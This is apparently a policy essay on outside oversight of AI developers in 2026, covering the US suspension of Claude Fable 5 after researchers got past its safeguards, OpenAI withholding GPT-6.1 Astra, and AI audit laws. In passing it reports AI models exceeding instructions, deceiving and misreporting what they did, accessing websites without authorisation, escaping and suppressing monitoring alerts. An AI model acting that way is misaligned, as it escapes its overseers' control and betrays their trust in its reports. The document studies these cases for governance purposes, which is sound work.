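The US government caused the suspension of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 shared an underlying model with Mythos 5 but had much stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners because of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), AISI, the US government and several private organisations spent thousands of hours before launch trying to break Fable 5's safeguards and found no universal jailbreak.

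On 12 June the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order did not formally require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it had little choice but to shut both models down for everyone.

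The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials. There may have been other reasons. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) mentions warnings from other companies and officials' concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no details of the security concern.

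Amazon was an odd source for an alarm because it had interests on both sides. It is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to Anthropic's models, so a suspension could cost it money, but it also develops competing models. Nobody had hired Amazon to assess Fable 5. It had no power over the release, but its finding had such an effect because it reached someone who did.

#### Whether the finding justified the order

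Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic's safeguards deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, to be sure of catching the harmful ones. Anthropic believed the Amazon technique had only got the model to do some of this harmless work.

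The government also had good reason to investigate a report that someone had got round the safeguards on Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic itself had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous for the public. The model's safety therefore depended on the safeguards being hard to get round. Whether officials needed to take the model away from everyone while they investigated is much more doubtful. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is the best public evidence of how serious the finding was. It suggests the finding was minor, but Anthropic had a stake in that conclusion.

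The two jailbreaks of 2026 had strangely different consequences. AISI's method for GPT-5.5 defeated the safeguards across a whole class of requests, while Amazon's seems to have been narrow. OpenAI launched its model without an independent check of the repair, and Anthropic lost its model for more than two weeks. Part of the difference is that OpenAI had changed its safeguards before launch, whereas Amazon's technique worked on a model already in use. But there was also no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four questions:

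- How much more can an attacker do with it than with existing tools?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
- How easily could someone find or obtain it?

A scale like this would make it easier to see when a reviewer was overreacting or a developer was playing down a serious fault. Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so the companies whose models would be rated on the scale have a large say in which scores count as dangerous.

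#### What the order achieved

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the technique. It says the classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. At exactly 99%, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, if each attempt were independent. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker.

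The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards. A body outside the company therefore examined the change before the model returned, which AISI had been unable to do with GPT-5.5. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets of safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which the order had treated as inadequate.

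The US Commerce Department let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. TechCentral's *Washington backs down on Anthropic AI export curbs*, which carries a Reuters report, states that the department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments.

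The episode shows that a developer takes the power to remove its model seriously. Anthropic produced a new safeguard in 18 days, although it didn't accept that the old one had failed in any important way. The order may also have influenced OpenAI, which agreed two weeks later to the government's request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, while saying that such oversight should not become the norm.

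The episode does not show that the government used the power well. Officials published no evidence, and the public can't tell whether Fable 5 was noticeably safer when it came back. Export controls were also poorly suited to the task, since they are meant to regulate what crosses a border. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. That criticism is fair, even though companies often support regulation in general and object when it affects them. A refusal reassures outsiders only if they have some reason to think the reviewer would have approved a safer model.

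### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

No outsider is known to have objected to GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns that led the company to hold it back. The Associated Press (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks but was too ready to exceed its instructions. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, cites press reports that also described it as more deceptive than its predecessor and said it failed to tell people what it had or had not done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it from giving up too easily.

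The Associated Press does not mention the company's Safety and Security Committee or any outside evaluator. The decision also can't be one of the committee's two known requests for delay, because Kolter had told the court about both requests four months earlier.

The committee could still have objected in private, or staff might have withdrawn the model because they expected the committee to object. The two earlier requests make the second possibility plausible. But OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious that week. It had just paused training of its most advanced models after its agents accessed government websites without authorisation, and its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the day after the announcement. A company with no safety committee might well have held back a model that exceeded its instructions. The decision is therefore almost no evidence of whether the committee's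 power works.

Outside evaluators may have had some indirect influence on OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6 Astra's successor. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, UK AISI published a finding that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI gave much the same fault as its reason for withholding the successor. OpenAI could have learned of the result before publication, but its researchers could equally have found the problem themselves. The public warning about Astra came more than three weeks after its release began.

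A dated record could show whether the committee or the staff was responsible for the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra. If the committee told management to delay the model while management still planned to launch it, the case would be strong evidence that the committee has real authority. If the staff had already decided on the delay before they briefed the committee, it would be evidence of the staff's good judgement.

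The distinction matters in practice because a developer can reverse its own decisions. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of an early language model, GPT-2, because of the harm it might do, and then released it nine months later. The release may have been reasonable, since little misuse had come to light. But OpenAI made both decisions itself, and the public had to trust it to be as careful the next time, when it might have far more to lose from a delay.

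### Which objections become public

Developers have considerable control over which objections become public. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, evaluators had to submit their work for approval before publishing it, and anything they discovered by using an unreleased model was confidential. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that surveyed developers about their safety practices, that it had the final say on what evaluators' material went into its system cards. Evaluators could publish freely only about tests they ran on their own after release.

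Some models had no outside evaluator who could object. In the same survey, xAI said that it had commissioned no independent tests of dangerous capabilities before releasing the model in question. Outside testing was rarer in earlier years. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* found that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 and then appeared to have had no special access for some time. The lack of objections from that period is mostly because there were no reviewers to raise them.

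Developers can look more responsive than they are when the faults they fix become public more often than the faults they don't. Suppose evaluators raise 40 serious objections and developers fix the fault in half of those cases. If 80% of the fixed faults become public but only 20% of the others, outsiders will see 16 fixed faults and 4 unfixed ones. They will think developers fix 80% of serious faults, when the true figure is 50%.

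The bias might also run the other way, because evaluators may speak up mainly when a developer ignores them, and a fault that a company fixes quietly may never be reported. Developers have published some awkward findings. Anthropic published Apollo's advice against deploying its model, and AISI's inability to check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 is public. But in both cases the developer said it had dealt with the problem, so these disclosures don't show how willing companies are to publish an objection they have decided to ignore.

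The published cases show that outside evaluation sometimes changes what developers do. OpenAI altered its safeguards after AISI broke them, and it changed its experiments on open-weight models because reviewers asked it to. But nobody can estimate how often developers respond without a list of the objections they received. Evaluators could create one by registering each serious objection with an independent body on the day they make it, before anyone knows how the developer will react. The details could stay confidential until the fault is fixed. The public would at least learn how many objections were still open when a model went on sale, and the register would have listed one for GPT-5.5.

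## What the law lets auditors of AI developers do

The UK AI Security Institute could not make OpenAI wait for a final check of GPT-5.5, because no law gave it that power. Several American legislatures have since taken up the auditing of AI developers, and the European Union has begun to enforce its own rules. Laws of this kind can have three effects:

- A *duty to be audited* means that a developer must let an outsider check its work.
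- A *duty to act on the result* means that it must fix what the auditor finds, or at least explain why it won't.
- A *power to stop a release* means that someone can keep a model off the market or take it off again.

A law can have one of these effects without the others. For example, it might require a developer to pay for an audit every year but let the developer ignore every audit.

| Law or agreement | Status in December 2026 | Duty to be audited | Duty to act on the result | Power to stop a release |
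|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits start in 2028 | Yes, every year | No | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; rules for auditors due by 2028 and 2029 | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | In force; the European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026 | No yearly audit, but the Commission can evaluate a model | Yes, if the Commission requests measures | Yes, for the Commission |
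| White House accord | Signed; voluntary | A promise only | No | No |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House of Representatives | Yes, every year | Regulations would say when | Yes, for the commerce secretary |

No auditor in the table can stop a release. Where that power exists, a public official holds it, and an auditor's report can at most be evidence that the official should use it.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

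Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, these developers must hire an outside auditor every year.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still replace a strict auditor the following year. Much the same pressure made pollution auditors in Gujarat lenient.

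The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can require auditors to read the material on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits would seriously hamper an audit of a case like the Hugging Face break-in, with its 70,000 messages and files.

The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any important departures and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as confidentiality allows.

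The developer does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. However, it violates the law if it breaks its own safety framework, so the state's attorney general could use the auditor's findings as evidence. Only the attorney general can sue, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

Those penalties are small for such large companies. In the inspection game described earlier, a developer that gains $10 million by breaking a rule complies only if its chance of getting caught exceeds 91% (10/11) with a $1 million penalty, or 77% (10/13) with a $3 million penalty. Few auditors could catch violations that reliably, though the threat of bad publicity would lower the chance needed.

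The audit also largely tests the developer against its own rules. The law lists the topics a framework must cover but lets the developer decide how dangerous a model may become. A developer with a lax framework could pass every year while one with a strict framework could fail, so the easiest way to prepare for an audit may be to promise less.

The protection for employees is also incomplete, because it doesn't cover reports to the outside auditor. A developer may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. After OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had worked with outside investigators, employees might reasonably want the same protection before speaking to an auditor.

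From January 2027, these developers must also file a disclosure statement before they can operate a model in Illinois. The statement mostly covers ownership and contact details, although having to file it before operating makes it look like a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which over a year comes to less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

### California and New York

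California's 2025 transparency law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act make developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), points out that neither law requires independent audits. Developers therefore don't have to choose an auditor, give one access or publish an audit report, and the public gets the developers' own account of their practices and incidents.

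According to *U.S.'s biggest state by population and economy passed four AI transparency bills*, California's SB 1047 would have required audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The two laws he signed in September 2026 regulate auditors without requiring developers to use them.

The final text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Hiring one is explicitly voluntary. A developer that does can choose its verifier and pay it market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Verifiers must report to the state each year on their methods and funding, but they don't have to report what they found at any particular company.

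Earlier versions of the law were more ambitious. One, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. Another would have shielded developers from liability if they met a private verifier's standards, according to AI Frontiers. In the final law, having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a developer can mention the audit in court and still lose.

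CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the official summary of the second law. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell certain AI audits in California. They can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and they must turn down audits if another tie would impair their independence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

Gujarat could also strike off auditors who filed false reports, and many filed them anyway. The summary of AB 1405 describes investigations of alleged violations but does not mention routine rechecks of auditors' work. A complaint is unlikely when the developer is happy with a lenient report and nobody else has seen the evidence.

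### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers have to test these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

A code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the law, adds a requirement that independent outside evaluators assess a model before release. The developer finds and pays the evaluators. It can go without them if the model is no riskier than a comparable model already known to be safe, or if the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. The full results go to the European Commission, and the public may see only a summary.

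In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then request that the developer comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

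The Commission can stop a model, and its experts don't depend on the developer for their fees. But a developer can put a model on the market without the Commission's approval, before anyone there has examined it. The Commission may then act too late if a mistake can't be undone, as with the release of an open-weight model.

### How audits of large platforms have worked

The EU has more experience with auditing social networks, online shops and search engines. Under Article 37 of its Digital Services Act, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Each service chooses its auditor and must give the auditor access to its data and premises. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative.

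A platform that gets anything but a clean opinion has one month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. It may reject them if it gives reasons and describes what it will do instead. It later publishes the audit and its response, with confidential information removed. This duty to act on the result is weak, but it goes further than the Illinois law.

Many of the first audits, which platforms published in late 2024, ended in a negative overall opinion. A negative conclusion on any one audited obligation makes the whole opinion negative. A platform with 50 obligations and a 97% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, would therefore have a 78% chance of a negative opinion. Readers have to look at the individual findings to tell platforms with one small failure from those with many serious ones.

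The results are still surprising, because the platforms had chosen and paid these auditors. One likely reason is that a negative opinion carries no automatic penalty, so an auditor can report a failure without shutting down part of its client's business. TÜV SÜD's engineers faced a much harder choice, because refusing to declare the Brumadinho dam stable would have stopped it from operating.

The audits have done less to prompt enforcement. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, its first fine under that law. But it had opened the investigation two years earlier, before auditors had finished their first reports, so the audits can't have prompted the investigation. The audits may have led platforms to make smaller fixes, but you could only find these by comparing each implementation report with the following year's audit.

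### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

Six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House accord with President Trump in September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it, so a signatory that ignored its auditor would face no penalty under the accord. A false public promise could still have legal consequences, because most states prohibit companies from misleading the public.

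The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would go much further. Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks, as in Illinois. Very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need assessments from a government-licensed verifier.

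These verifiers would have to judge whether a company's precautions are "acceptable", which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. So a verifier could fail a company that had followed its own framework perfectly. But there is no agreed method for weighing, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of a deadly epidemic, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

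Under the bill's most original provision, a verifier loses its licence if a model it assessed turns out to have lacked acceptable precautions. It can keep the licence by showing that it identified the fault and recommended adequate fixes, and that the developer's failure to make them was to blame. Staying silent would then be riskier for the verifier than upsetting its client, the reverse of the incentive at Brumadinho.

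The rule could also encourage verifiers to warn about everything. Suppose 20% of models are unsafe and a verifier flags 90% of those. If it also flags 10% of safe models, a flag raises the chance that a model is unsafe from 20% to 69%. If it instead flags 80% of safe models to protect its licence, a flag raises the chance only to 22%, and developers would have good reason to ignore it. Regulators would need to penalise baseless warnings as well as missed faults.

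The bill's penalties are also larger. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day under the bill's transparency and reporting rules. A 90-day violation could cost $90 million, and a developer that stood to gain $10 million from it would comply if it had more than a 10% chance of getting caught. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the commerce secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Disobeying such an order could bring a $10 million penalty or up to ten years in prison.

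None of this is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January has to be reintroduced in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers.

The bill's effect on the Illinois audits is also unclear. As introduced, it would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, including third-party audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan proposed in November to let more protective state laws survive, though she had not released the full text. Someone would still have to decide which law protects people more. For example, Illinois requires an auditor to assess every covered developer's internal controls, whereas a federal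 verifier would examine only the very largest developers but could question whether their frameworks were adequate.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts can also act after harm has occurred. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His office had negotiated the 2025 agreement on the company's safety committee. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from what he calls risky conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

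Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived people about its safety and created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the public at large. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta also alleges the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before.

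OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general, but his office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. Neither the break-in alone nor the fact that other developers have the same problem shows whether OpenAI took enough care.

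The complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own publications. Bonta cites the company's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a later paper's finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. An outside reviewer's written warning could also be used in court to show that the developer knew about a danger.

Liability could therefore give a reviewer influence over a developer even if the reviewer has no other power. Suppose a fault would cost $5 million to fix and, if left unfixed, has a 2% chance of causing $500 million of damage. Without a written warning, a court might hold the developer liable in 20% of such cases. The developer's expected cost would be $2 million (0.02 × 0.2 × $500 million), which is less than the cost of the repair, so it would not fix the fault. If a written warning raised that share to 80%, the expected cost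 would be $8 million and the developer would pay for the repair.

With the same figures, a developer might not want to be warned, because it expects to lose $2 million without the audit but would spend $5 million on the repair with it, leaving it $3 million worse off. If it had the choice, it might avoid the audit, ask for a narrow one, or prefer to hear bad news by telephone rather than in writing. Lawsuits that quote a company's published findings could also discourage it from publishing more.

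A duty to be audited closes off the first of these escapes, so liability and the Illinois law would work better together than either does alone. California's SB 813 instead tries to reward audits by making them relevant in court. But the bill makes only the fact of an audit relevant, so a developer that had ignored its auditor could still cite the audit. Judges would also need to see the findings and how the developer responded.

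Liability is slow. In the Brumadinho case, the Munich court began hearing TÜV SÜD's engineers almost eight years after the dam collapsed. Liability also loses its force when a disaster would cost far more than the company could pay. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that a June draft of the federal legislation would have shielded licensed verifiers from liability. This would have protected verifiers that ignored a problem as well as those that gave an unwelcome warning.

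### Whether the law should include a veto

One good reason to hesitate before giving any reviewer a legal veto over AI models is that reviews could be slow. An agency that took six months to review each model might approve it just as the developer had its successor ready.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and these add up when several governments have a veto. If five regulators each wrongly block 10% of safe models, and judge independently, only 59% of safe models get through all five. This gives developers a fair reason to want one national standard, though they would also prefer that standard to be lenient.

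A veto over releases would attract people who want to misuse it. A government could delay a model because the company had criticised that government, and a developer could lobby against a rival's release. Experts are also scarce, and a regulator that had to approve every release would need many of the people who now work as outside evaluators.

These objections are strongest against a system in which officials must license every model. A narrower power to hold a release for a short, fixed time, on grounds that the law sets out in advance, would avoid much of the trouble. The regulator would publish its reasons and need a judge's approval to extend the hold. Some grounds would take little expertise to judge, such as a developer's refusal to let an evaluator verify a repair. With GPT-5.5, an official would only have had to notice that the final check had not happened.

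Weaker evidence can also justify a short hold than a long one. Suppose each day of delay costs the public $10 million and a dangerous release would cost it $10 billion. A 14-day hold costs $140 million, so it is worthwhile if it has more than a 1.4% chance of preventing such a release. A 180-day hold costs $1.8 billion, so the chance must be above 18%.

Leaving a veto out of the law doesn't remove the serious risk of political misuse. The US government has already used export controls to take a model, Claude Fable 5, off the market without publishing its evidence. A statute that states the grounds for refusal and gives a right of appeal would leave officials less room to refuse arbitrarily than they have now.

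The shortage of experts is a harder problem to solve. When a short hold ends, someone has to decide what to do next, and a regulator with too few specialists may have learned nothing by then, so a developer could simply wait out the hold. Requiring the developer to show that it has fixed the problem would help, provided that the regulator can judge the evidence.

Lawmakers would also have to choose who holds the power to stop a release. Giving it to the auditor would avoid delay, but an auditor whose negative opinion automatically stopped a release would come under far more pressure from its client than the auditors of online platforms do. The auditor can be frank more easily if an official decides, but the official may do too little about the warning, as supervisors did at Silicon Valley Bank. Requiring the official to publish a reply to every serious finding by a deadline would at least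 make inaction visible.
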